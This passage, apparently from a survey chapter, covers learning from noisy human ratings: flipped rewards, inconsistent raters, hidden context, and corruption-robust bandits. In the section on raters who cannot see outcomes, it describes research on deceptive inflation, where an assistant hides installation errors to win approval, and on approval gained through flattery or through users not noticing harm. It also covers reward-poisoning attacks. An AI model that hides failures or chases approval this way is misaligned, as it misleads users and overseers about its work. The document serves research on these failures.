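Random variation did the most damage of the three kinds of noise, but the systems kept most of their gains even when it was as large as in human ratings. The skew results also fit the flip model, in which a rater who is equally harsh about everything lowers the ratings without changing their order. However, the test was favourable because over 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had already appeared in the first stage, and the noise depended only on a translation's score, not on its content.

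### Simulated ratings for answers

Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) used the flip model in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*. They trained systems on 64, 256 or 1,024 labelled questions and then let them learn from simulated ratings on up to about 100,000 more. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the answer key exactly and −0.1 if it didn't. In some runs, they flipped 8% or 20% of the rewards at random.

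Flipping 8% of the rewards barely changed the final scores wherever learning had worked without flips. At 20%, systems that started strong still learned, but one that began with only 64 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, failed. Without flips, that system had improved from an F1 score of 18 to 81.6.

The reward scale may explain that failure. With 20% flips, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.12. Because these systems always gave their most likely answer instead of sampling, this upward shift does not cancel out, and training makes the typical wrong answer more likely. A strong system can still learn because it gives many right answers, which earn +0.78 on average, but a weak one mostly reinforces its own mistakes. The average reward for a wrong answer is still slightly negative at 8% flips and becomes positive at about 9%. The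 small penalty limits the harm from false disapprovals but increases the harm from false approvals. With a penalty of −1, wrong answers would have averaged −0.6 even at 20% flips.

Some systems failed even without added noise. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions paired with web pages, the system with 64 examples fell from a score of 34.4 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues suspect the answer key was at fault, because a program had matched the questions to pages. They also warn that mistakes in real feedback are likely to be more systematic than random flips.

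### Noisy checkers for language models

Recent work on random errors in binary rewards is mostly about language models that learn to write code or solve problems while a program checks their answers. The errors come from the checker, or from researchers who corrupt its results, not from human raters.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each problem as a small bandit whose actions are the model's different ways of solving it. They define J as 1 − e₀ − e₁ and derive that the share of wrong answers shrinks when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and grows when J is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, deliberately corrupting the test results used in training. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

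In their analysis, the number of training steps grows as 1/J, so 30% errors of both kinds would multiply it by 2.5 instead of 6.25. Their factor is smaller because their equations follow the average update and so account only for the weaker signal. The factor of 6.25 also includes the extra ratings needed to average out chance, so it is the relevant one for a designer who pays for each rating.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different patterns of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with several attempts at each problem in every step, and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted the test results for every attempt at a problem. The model scored 0.890 when no results were inverted. The average score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of problems inverted, was 2 points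 lower at 30%, and dropped sharply from 40%. Because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

Because the method subtracts the group's average reward, inverting a whole group exactly reverses the update for that problem. This is a mild kind of error, since correct updates outnumber reversed ones as long as the error rate is below 50%. A person's mistakes are more like separate flips for each attempt, which can change the order of attempts within a group. At a rate of 10%, whole-group flips reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while separate flips reduced it to 0.864, though the result for separate flips comes from only two runs.

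These experiments also generated new rating errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a false approval in one pass could disappear in the next. Errors in logged ratings persist, so CerealBar's agent retrained on the same mistakes in every round, and a large network can memorise them. The results of these experiments are therefore probably too optimistic about learning from stored human ratings.

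Other studies differ on how much noise models can tolerate. Plesner and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even with incorrect rewards, and a reply by Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that noise does hurt. If a model can improve with incorrect rewards, its improvement doesn't show that the rewards were correct.

### Customer ratings that did not help

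In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with real eBay customers. They had 148,000 star ratings for 69,412 product titles that eBay's system had translated from English into Spanish. They used the ratings to train a different translation system, which had not been trained on product titles before.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), and the experts barely agreed with each other. Three other annotators looked at 2,000 of the customers' ratings and agreed with only 42.3%.

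To test whether the ratings were any use, Kreutzer and colleagues shuffled them, so that each translation got some other translation's rating, and trained again:

| Training | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Customers' star ratings | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled | 28.19 |
| Simulated ratings computed from human translations | 30.19 |
| Simulated ratings, shuffled | 28.20 |

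Training on the customers' ratings did no better than training on shuffled ones, but the same method learned from simulated ratings, so the fault was in the customers' ratings. In the flip model, their error rates added up to about 1. Pressing the wrong star by accident can't account for that. The customers may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

Imitating the logged translations raised BLEU to 34.47. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and using a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, but the difference between these two was not significant. The system improved because it saw product titles translated by eBay's own system, regardless of how customers rated them. Without the random selection for comparison, the five-star result would have seemed to show that the ratings helped.

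Customers' searches were more useful. Customers have little reason to rate a translation carefully, but they do have a reason to type the right word when they search for a product. When a customer typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded each word of the title that matched the query. The resulting system raised the BLEU score from 28.38 to 34.52, but most of that gain again came from imitation, since training on the same titles without the word rewards gave 34.39. The clearer benefit was that translations contained 68.1% of the customers' query words instead of 63.2%, although that is also what the training rewarded.

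### Measuring the error rates

The shuffling test compares training on real ratings with training on shuffled ones, so it needs a second training run but no new data. If both give the same result, no correction can help, because the correction would divide by a number close to zero. If the real ratings do better, a designer can estimate how often they are wrong.

One way is to show raters some items twice. If a rater makes independent mistakes at a rate e, the two ratings disagree with probability d = 2e(1 − e), so

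$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}$$

and 18% disagreement means an error rate of 10%. The repeat has to come late enough for the rater to have forgotten the first answer. Two different raters can also judge the same item, with the same formula. Neither version detects a mistake that raters make every time.

With three or more raters per item, the designer can treat the majority rating as the truth and count how often individual raters disagree with it, separately for good and bad actions. Wang and colleagues estimate both error rates this way, using repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation. They point out that this works only if the true reward is fixed. Two customers can disagree about reply A without either being mistaken, because it solved the problem for one and not for the other. The raters should therefore all judge the same recorded case, such as whether the reply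 solved one particular customer's problem.

Having three raters judge each item is useful for measuring mistakes but a poor way to reduce them. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. A learner comparing two middling actions by majority vote would then need 3.4 times as many ratings as with a perfect rater, but only 1.6 times as many if each rating went to a different action. Voting makes more sense if new actions are expensive to collect, as in a game that needs a paid player.

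The most informative check is to audit a sample by hand, with separate samples of positive and negative ratings. Suppose a log has 9,000 approvals and 1,000 disapprovals. The designer checks 200 of each and finds that 5% of the approvals and 30% of the disapprovals were wrong. For the whole log, that means:

| | Approved | Disapproved | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good actions | 8,550 | 300 | e₁ = 3% |
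| Bad actions | 450 | 700 | e₀ = 39% |

Only 7.5% of all ratings are wrong, but raters approve 39% of the bad actions (e₀). The factor 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)² is therefore 3.0, whereas equal error rates of 7.5% would give 1.4. With 200 approvals checked, the estimate of e₀ could be from about 20% to 50%, so most of the auditing time should go to approvals.

The errors behind CerealBar's 7% were probably imbalanced in a similar way. If leaders had wrongly criticised 7% of good actions, even a perfect follower would have received as large a share of negative ratings as the real follower did in the last round, when it still made mistakes. If the overall error rate was still 7%, leaders must have criticised less than 7% of good actions and approved more than 7% of bad ones.

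Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, what a learner observes during training is generally not enough to detect those errors, so audits have to come from outside the training data. They used audits of some of the answers to build a correction that makes wrongly accepted answers less likely and correct ones more likely. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward for the errors. In tests on contextual bandits and a language model, auditing only part of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

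## Raters who judge inconsistently or cannot see the result

Random rating errors don't change which action is rated best on average, as long as they affect every action equally. But ratings also vary with who gives them, when, and what the rater can see, and the resulting errors may favour one action over another. The learner can then settle on the worse action, and more ratings will increase its confidence in that choice.

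### How a worse action earns more approval

Suppose the help-page assistant has two ways to answer a message. Action A solves the problem 60% of the time, but its wording is so confident that half of the customers it fails press thumbs-up anyway. Action B solves the problem 75% of the time and gets no false approvals. With either action, every customer who gets a working answer presses thumbs-up. An action with success rate s has an approval rate of

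$$s\,(1 - e_1) + (1 - s)\,e_0$$

where e₀ and e₁ are the rates of false approval and false disapproval for that particular action. For A this comes to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, and for B it is 75%. A learner that maximises approval will choose A.

The reversal depends on how the errors are divided between the two actions. If the assistant uses both actions equally often, only 10% of the ratings are wrong. If the same number of false approvals were spread evenly, so that customers approved of 31% of each action's failures, A would get 72% approval and B 83%, and the learner would correctly choose B. If customers approve of none of B's failures, A overtakes B only when they approve of more than 37.5% of A's.

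With 100 ratings of each action, A is ahead about four times in five, and with 1,000 it is ahead more than 99% of the time. Correcting the rewards with one pair of error rates for the whole log doesn't help either, because it rescales and shifts every reward in the same way, leaving their order unchanged. The designer has to measure false approvals separately for A and B.

Recent evidence suggests that manner can affect approval in this way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model different instructions on how to treat users. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without such instructions. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They found the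 accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the versions told to flatter users no higher than the uninstructed model. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. These people were not rating the answers from the accuracy test, so the study doesn't measure false approvals, but it does show that satisfaction can change without a detectable change in results.

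### Raters who disagree, even with themselves

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked students fluent in German and English to judge 800 machine translations of talks. Sixteen students rated translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose the better of two. A quarter of the translations came up twice, so the experiment also measured whether people agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

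| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after adjusting for how each one uses the scale | 0.28 | n/a |
| Between a rater's first and second judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Comparing two options was not clearly more reliable here than scoring one, though people often assume it is easier. Even the difference between 0.40 and 0.51 could be due to chance.

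If α is read as a share of variance, roughly 28% of the variation in a single five-point rating reflects a judgement that the raters share, 12% reflects lasting personal taste, and 60% changes when the same person rates the same translation again. Averaging greatly reduces that last part. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, an average over 16 such raters would have a reliability of about 0.86, though it would still include any mistakes that all the raters make.

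Raters disagreed more about omissions in a translation, which were harder to catch, than about obvious faults such as over-literal wording. A system that drops a difficult phrase could therefore get more false approvals than one that translates it clumsily.

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the ratings to improve a translation system that had never trained on talks. They tried training directly on the 800 rated translations, and they also trained a separate model to estimate the rating of any new translation:

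| Source of the reward | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Model of the human ratings | 28.1 |
| Model of the ratings from the 8 most consistent raters | 28.1 |
| Model of simulated, error-free ratings of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated ratings | 32.5 |

Replacing the human ratings with error-free ones would have gained only 0.1 points, while unlimited ratings would have gained more than 4, so at this scale the shortage of ratings mattered far more than the disagreement. Some of the 1.1-point gain may not come from the students, because most of the estimating model's training examples were other translations that a program had scored by comparing them with human translations. The students were also much more careful than the eBay customers from whose star ratings a similar system had learned nothing. If a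 designer can choose, a few hundred considered judgements are probably more useful than a large log of careless ones.

### When groups want different things

Two raters can also disagree because each is right about their own needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the assistant on everybody's feedback without recording who gave it, and the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

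Suppose that 80% of the users are from high-income families and that the approval rates are:

| Reply | High-income users | Low-income users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the grant | 40% | 95% | 51% |
| Leaves it out | 60% | 20% | 52% |

Leaving the grant out wins by one point but lowers approval among low-income users by 75 points. If the context included the user's income, the assistant could give each group its preferred reply and reach 67% approval overall. Nobody has made a mistake, so neither error correction nor a larger log would help.

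Siththaranjan and colleagues call any influence on a rating that the learner can't observe *hidden context*. They proved that how a learner averages over it depends on the kind of feedback. If people report how much a reply is worth to them, fitting a model to those scores recovers the average benefit. Learning from comparisons instead ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average chance that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose four in five users are high-income, and mentioning the grant lowers a reply's benefit by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 10 for each low-income user. The average user gains 1.2 points, yet four comparisons in five favor the reply that leaves the grant out. A thumbs-up has a similar weakness, because it counts the same from someone who found the reply pleasant and someone who can now afford college.

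They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement that an average would hide. The method detected a conflict in a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It doesn't directly apply to single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because an approval rate of 50% looks the same whether every user is undecided or half love the reply and half hate it. A designer needs several ratings from each person to tell these cases apart, or a guess at what divides users that can be included in the context.

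### Changing standards and changing raters

People also judge an action against the learner's recent behavior, so their standards rise as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues found this with a virtual dog.

Drift in raters' standards distorts comparisons most when the learner tries different actions at different times. Suppose raters would approve of action A 80% of the time and action B 90% in round 1, but become stricter and would approve of A 60% of the time and B 70% by round 5. If all the ratings of A come from round 1 and all those of B from round 5, A appears better, at 80% to 70%, even though B is better in both rounds. Subtracting each round's average reward doesn't solve this, since both actions would end up at zero. The designer has to make the learner try each action at least a small share of the time in every round, and compare the actions only within rounds.

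The mix of people who press the button can also change, even if each person's standards stay fixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of personal crisis and of heavy reliance on the chatbot became more common in this sample, rising sharply around June 2025. The study couldn't establish why. One possibility is that as the model made fewer basic errors, fewer people pressed thumbs-down for that reason, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

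This effect can be large. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 20 concern a personal crisis, 300 contain a basic error and 680 are ordinary successes. Half the users in the first two groups rate their conversation, and 5% of those in the third do. Crises then make up 5% of the 194 ratings. If a better model turns 250 of the errors into ordinary successes, the log shrinks to about 82 ratings, of which 12% concern crises, although crises are no more common than before. A learner trained on this log will give crises more than twice as much weight as it would have before the improvement. A designer can check for such shifts by asking a random sample of users to rate their conversations and comparing their answers with those of the volunteers.

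### What the rater cannot see

The same study compared how often users pressed thumbs-up in different kinds of conversation. Approval was above average where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or taking over their decisions, for instance by confirming a suspicion it should have questioned. It was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was far below average where users had relied on Claude's word and acted, or judged someone, in ways that did not fit their own values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. The approval rate thus seems to depend on whether the user has noticed the harm. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and *Who's in Charge?* has no data on how the same users would have rated a different reply.

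Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a learner does when raters see only part of what happened. In effect, it stops maximising the true result, G, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rater}}[\,G \mid o\,]\;\big]$$

where o is what the rater observes and the inner average runs over what the rater believes may have happened.

The main example is an assistant that installs software while the user watches a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log stays empty, as it would if the assistant had never tried. Suppose a success is worth 1, no attempt 0 and a visible failure −1, while a hidden failure is worth −1.5 because it is harder to repair. If half of all installations succeed, installing openly is worth 0 on average and suppressing errors is worth −0.25. A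 trusting user who sees an empty log assumes the assistant never tried, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5. Installing openly looks better only to a user who thinks an empty log is more than two-thirds likely to hide a failure. In experiments with simulated raters, the trained assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion is also harmful. If an empty log makes users doubt that an installation succeeded, the assistant learns to print long reports that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the system sacrifices real performance to keep raters from underestimating it. They call the opposite failure *deceptive inflation*, where the system gains approval by making raters overestimate it. They proved that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that looks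 best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

A learner can allow for the rater's limited view if it knows exactly what the rater saw and believed. In four small test cases, such a learner found the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. An ordinary learner never found it. The first learner failed in the remaining case because a successful installation looks the same with or without the suppressed messages, so it could not learn from any number of ratings which the user preferred. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to determine than a simulated rater's.

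### Small models that learned from users every night

Kongsilp shows how false approvals can affect a system that learns from its users for weeks or months. In each of 127 runs, a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model's score on 50 unseen shopping requests began at about 13 out of 100.

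When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached the low sixties within a week and stayed there. When a model judged its own work, the score improved for a few days and then declined, even though the model was given the user's reaction. Kongsilp therefore built a separate classifier that received the request and the user's reaction, but not what the model had done. The classifier stayed fixed during each run, so the model's training could not alter it.

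One version of the classifier was used with simulated users who behaved somewhat like real people. Some praised or complained, while others said nothing, settled for less or politely gave up. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 within two weeks. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of these three runs had trained on one to three reactions from users who had politely given up, which the classifier had misclassified as successes. In one case, the user asked for a pair of loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The classifier gave this reaction its top score.

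The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, changing the subject and thanks for the effort didn't count, and the model learned nothing from them. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The stricter classifier also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction instead of 70%. Kongsilp wrote its guidelines after seeing the earlier failure and included an example almost identical to the loafers conversation, so the test was not independent.

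| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true outcome (one run) | 64 | 61 on day 365 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user (five runs) | 15 on average | 5 on average on day 365 |
| The earlier classifier (five runs) | 55, 57 and three between 0 and 3 | Ended on day 14 |
| The stricter classifier (five runs) | Four between 53 and 60, one at 0 | Four between 9 and 22, one at 0, on day 60 |

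One of the stricter classifier's runs collapsed early, after a single false approval on the first night. Its other four runs faded later, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. These four had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for runs that used the true outcome. Having so few lessons is the most obvious explanation, although some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on seven lessons or fewer. Kongsilp didn't test this explanation with a run that used the true outcome but allowed only two lessons a day.

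In a second environment, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customer couldn't see. Customers often sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. The stricter classifier classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Training on these reactions reduced the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also reduced it to 13%, probably because most of the conversations selected that way came from airline tasks and the model lost skill at other tasks. On airline tasks, the success rate was 35% after training on outcomes and 2% after training on reactions.

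The airline results look like a real case of the reversal. Before any training, the classifier found approval after 6% of the airline tasks the model completed correctly and 30% of those it failed. In some airline tasks the correct answer was to refuse the customer's request, which may explain why approval so rarely followed correct work. In retail tasks, approval was more common after successes (50%) than after failures (6%). Using one pair of error rates for both kinds of task would have hidden the problem.

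Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. This overstates the effect, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the classifier, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that run never had a lesson to train on.

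This fragility may not carry over to other systems. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and most of what they learned in WebShop was to press the "buy" button instead of browsing until time ran out. On the first night, a single false approval could make up most of the training data. The users were all simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often the WebShop ones would be polite about a failure. A larger model trained on thousands of ratings is unlikely to collapse because of one misread thank-you. The customer-service result is harder to dismiss, because even a system that read every reaction correctly couldn't recover what the customer didn't know.

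### What a designer can change

Treating unclear reactions as missing is the easiest improvement, and it helps most at the start, when each rating affects learning most. But it leaves less data to learn from and favours users who express themselves plainly, so a service that discards many reactions should ask some of the unclear users directly whether the answer worked.

Modelling raters separately requires a log that records who gave each rating. The simplest model subtracts each person's approval rate from their ratings. A thumbs-up from someone who approves of 95% of replies then counts as +0.05 and a thumbs-down as −0.95, while for someone who approves of 40% they count as +0.6 and −0.4. This works only for people with a fair number of ratings, and only if they all see a similar mix of actions. A designer who drops unreliable raters should look for people who contradict themselves, because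 dropping those who disagree with the majority would remove the low-income students in the college example.

Telling raters the outcome before they rate can make a large difference. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants with simulated raters. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the other from ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then used one or the other to choose a product:

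| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two assistants. Liang and colleagues explain that a person who rates at once has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's claims influence that prediction. They simulated the outcomes used in training, and argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps if its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. A help page can use real outcomes by asking for the rating the next day or checking whether the customer logged in. If showing raters the full outcome is expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few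 fully informed ratings with many cheap ones.

When people edit the system's work, their final version can replace the rating. Dong, Liang and colleagues (*Echo*, 2026) trained a code-completion system on the code that programmers eventually kept, reasoning that people who are responsible for the result will correct it. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance is itself a form of immediate approval, so the increase alone doesn't show that the code was better.

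As with random mistakes, auditors should start with approvals, but here they also have to sort them by action. In the opening example, a pooled audit would show that 13% of approvals were false, but not that the ratings had reversed the ranking of the two actions. Checking 100 approvals of each action would turn up about 25 false ones for A and none for B. Since neither action gets false disapprovals, its success rate is its approval rate multiplied by the share of its approvals that are correct, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% for A and 75% for B. With samples of that size, the estimate for A could be off by about seven points, but B would still be ahead. The auditors must be able to see the outcome, or they will approve of the same failures as the customers did.

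## Raters who try to steer what the system learns

A *strategic rater* presses the wrong button on purpose to change what the system learns, unlike a customer who makes an honest mistake by thanking the assistant for a fix that failed.

Suppose 100 regular customers of the help page have each tried replies A and B. A satisfies 80 of them and B satisfies 75. Ten customers who are satisfied with both like B better, so they start pressing thumbs-down whenever they get A. A's approval drops to 70%, and the assistant switches to B. The ten customers now always get their favourite, but five fewer customers get a reply that satisfies them.

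These ten raters only want their own taste to count for more, whereas an attacker wants the system to do harm. For example, a competitor might want the page to give useless answers, and a thief might want it to tell people to switch off two-step login. A designer can try to ensure that raters like these ten gain nothing by lying. That doesn't help against an attacker, who sincerely wants the system to fail, so the designer also has to limit what hostile ratings can do.

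### A budget for false ratings

The theory of *corrupted bandits* makes no assumption about what an attacker wants. At each step the learner picks an action, and an adversary who has seen the action and its reward r_t adds an amount c_t of its own choosing. The learner sees only r_t + c_t. The *corruption budget* C limits the total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t| \le C$$

If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, each false rating changes the reward by 1, so C is the number of false ratings. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards.

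He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, studied the case in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. If the learner knows C, their algorithm keeps regret, leaving out logarithmic factors, to the order of

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

The first term is the regret from learning with honest raters, and the second is the regret added by the attack. Earlier algorithms for the same problem had a second term of dC√T. With ten features, a million ratings and 100 false ones, that term is a million, too large for the bound to guarantee anything, while the new term is 1,000.

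In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are d actions and only one is good. Whenever the learner tries the good one, the adversary uses 1 unit of its budget C to make it look as bad as the rest. The learner has to try every action about C times before the budget runs out, and nearly all of those dC trials go to bad actions.

The table gives the bound as an average loss per rating for ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms:

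| Ratings (T) | No false ratings | 100 false ratings | 1% of ratings false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The system can survive a fixed number of false ratings because their effect fades as honest ratings accumulate. If a fixed share of ratings is false, however, the bound grows in proportion to T, and the average loss never falls below 10%, however long the system learns. When 10% of ratings are false, the bound reaches one lost thumbs-up per customer, so it guarantees nothing. Honest mistakes at the same rate would merely slow learning if they affected every action equally, but an attacker can aim every false rating at the best reply.

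### Less weight for unfamiliar cases

A false rating does most damage where the learner has little else to go on. He and colleagues therefore multiply each rating by a weight

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\alpha}{u}\right)$$

where u measures the learner's uncertainty about that action in that context, given the ratings so far. If each reply has its own feature, u is 1/√n, where n is the total weight of the reply's earlier ratings plus a starting constant of 1. With α = 0.1, the first rating of a new reply counts for a tenth of a full rating. Ratings count half when n reaches 25 and fully when it reaches 100.

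A false rating can shift the learner's estimates by at most w × u, which never exceeds α, so the whole attack can shift them by at most αC. He et al. set α to about √d/C, which makes that maximum shift about as large as the ordinary noise in the ratings.

The algorithm doesn't identify which ratings are false, so honest ratings of unfamiliar cases lose weight too. With ten features, α = 0.1 corresponds to a budget of about 32 false ratings. For a budget of 1,000, α is about 0.003, and the first rating of something new hardly counts. This protection makes the assistant slower to learn from people with unusual problems.

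Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that propensity weighting can instead amplify false ratings, because it divides each reward by its propensity. If the assistant gives reply C to 2% of customers, one false rating of C counts as much as 50 unweighted ratings. An attacker can therefore get the most influence per rating by waiting for rare actions. Suhr and Artzi's rule caps weights at 1, which also prevents this amplification, although they adopted the cap for other reasons.

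A designer rarely knows C, the number of false ratings. He et al. suggest using √T as a guess, where T is the total number of ratings. This keeps regret near d√T as long as C is no higher than √T. The guess covers 1,000 false ratings in a million (0.1%), but only 10,000 in a hundred million (0.01%). They also proved that any algorithm with near-optimal regret without an attack must fail badly in the worst case once C is well above √T. An algorithm that tolerates more false ratings therefore learns more slowly when every rater is honest. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) found the same trade-off in experiments. Its robust algorithm did worse than ordinary ones when nothing was corrupted, but far better than most of them when C was 180 or more.

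### Later results, and which of them cover thumbs

The timing of the corruption also matters. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares a *strong* adversary, who sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption, with a *weak* one, who has to choose beforehand. Against the weak adversary, the regret added by the attack falls from dC to √d·C, but only if the learner picks its actions at random, because the adversary can predict what a deterministic learner will do.

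Thumbs belong in the harder category because a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding what feedback to give, as Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) observe in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Their defence adds C/(k + 1) to the estimated reward of an action with k ratings so far, which is enough to cancel the worst the attacker could have done. With C = 10, the bonus is 0.91 after ten ratings and 0.1 after a hundred. This prevents an attacker from getting the best reply discarded early, while a bad reply loses its bonus as the assistant keeps trying it.

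Most of this theory concerns numerical scores whose average is a weighted sum of features. It also covers yes/no ratings if the chance of approval is such a sum. This is always true for a fixed list of replies to one kind of message, because each reply can have its own feature. The help page has three replies, so d = 3. When features describe many different messages, the logistic model is the more natural choice.

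*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) covers that model, and so covers yes/no ratings directly. Its algorithm uses similar weights and doesn't need to store old ratings. In its bound, the loss from an attack is about dκC, where κ again measures how flat the logistic curve gets. If approval rates always lie between 20% and 80%, κ is about 6, so the loss from 100 false ratings with ten features is about 6,000 thumbs-up, compared with 1,000 without the κ factor. At κ = 1,000, the bound is useless for most services. Kim and colleagues proved that a loss of dC is unavoidable, but whether the extra factor of κ is also unavoidable remains open.

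Other extensions relax different assumptions. Di and Gu let the true rewards change from step to step, as they might if raters' standards drift, and still get d√T + dC, but their method for very large sets of actions is too slow to run. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow rewards with extreme outliers and an unknown C. Allowing outliers is useful for measures such as money spent, but not for thumbs, which take only two values. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, take a general method for rewards between 0 and 1, including logistic ones, and extend it to corrupted rewards. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies an adversary that can only flip labels, as a false thumb does, but its labels come from comparisons between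 two actions.

### Raters with a taste of their own

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who compare pairs of outputs and want the final policy to suit them. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof.

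Their simplest example, which fits the help page well, has two raters. One cares only about brevity and the other only about detail. Reply A is worth 0.5 to each of them. Reply B is very short, and is worth 0.75 to the first rater and 0 to the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, A seems to be worth 0 to them, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses 0.5.

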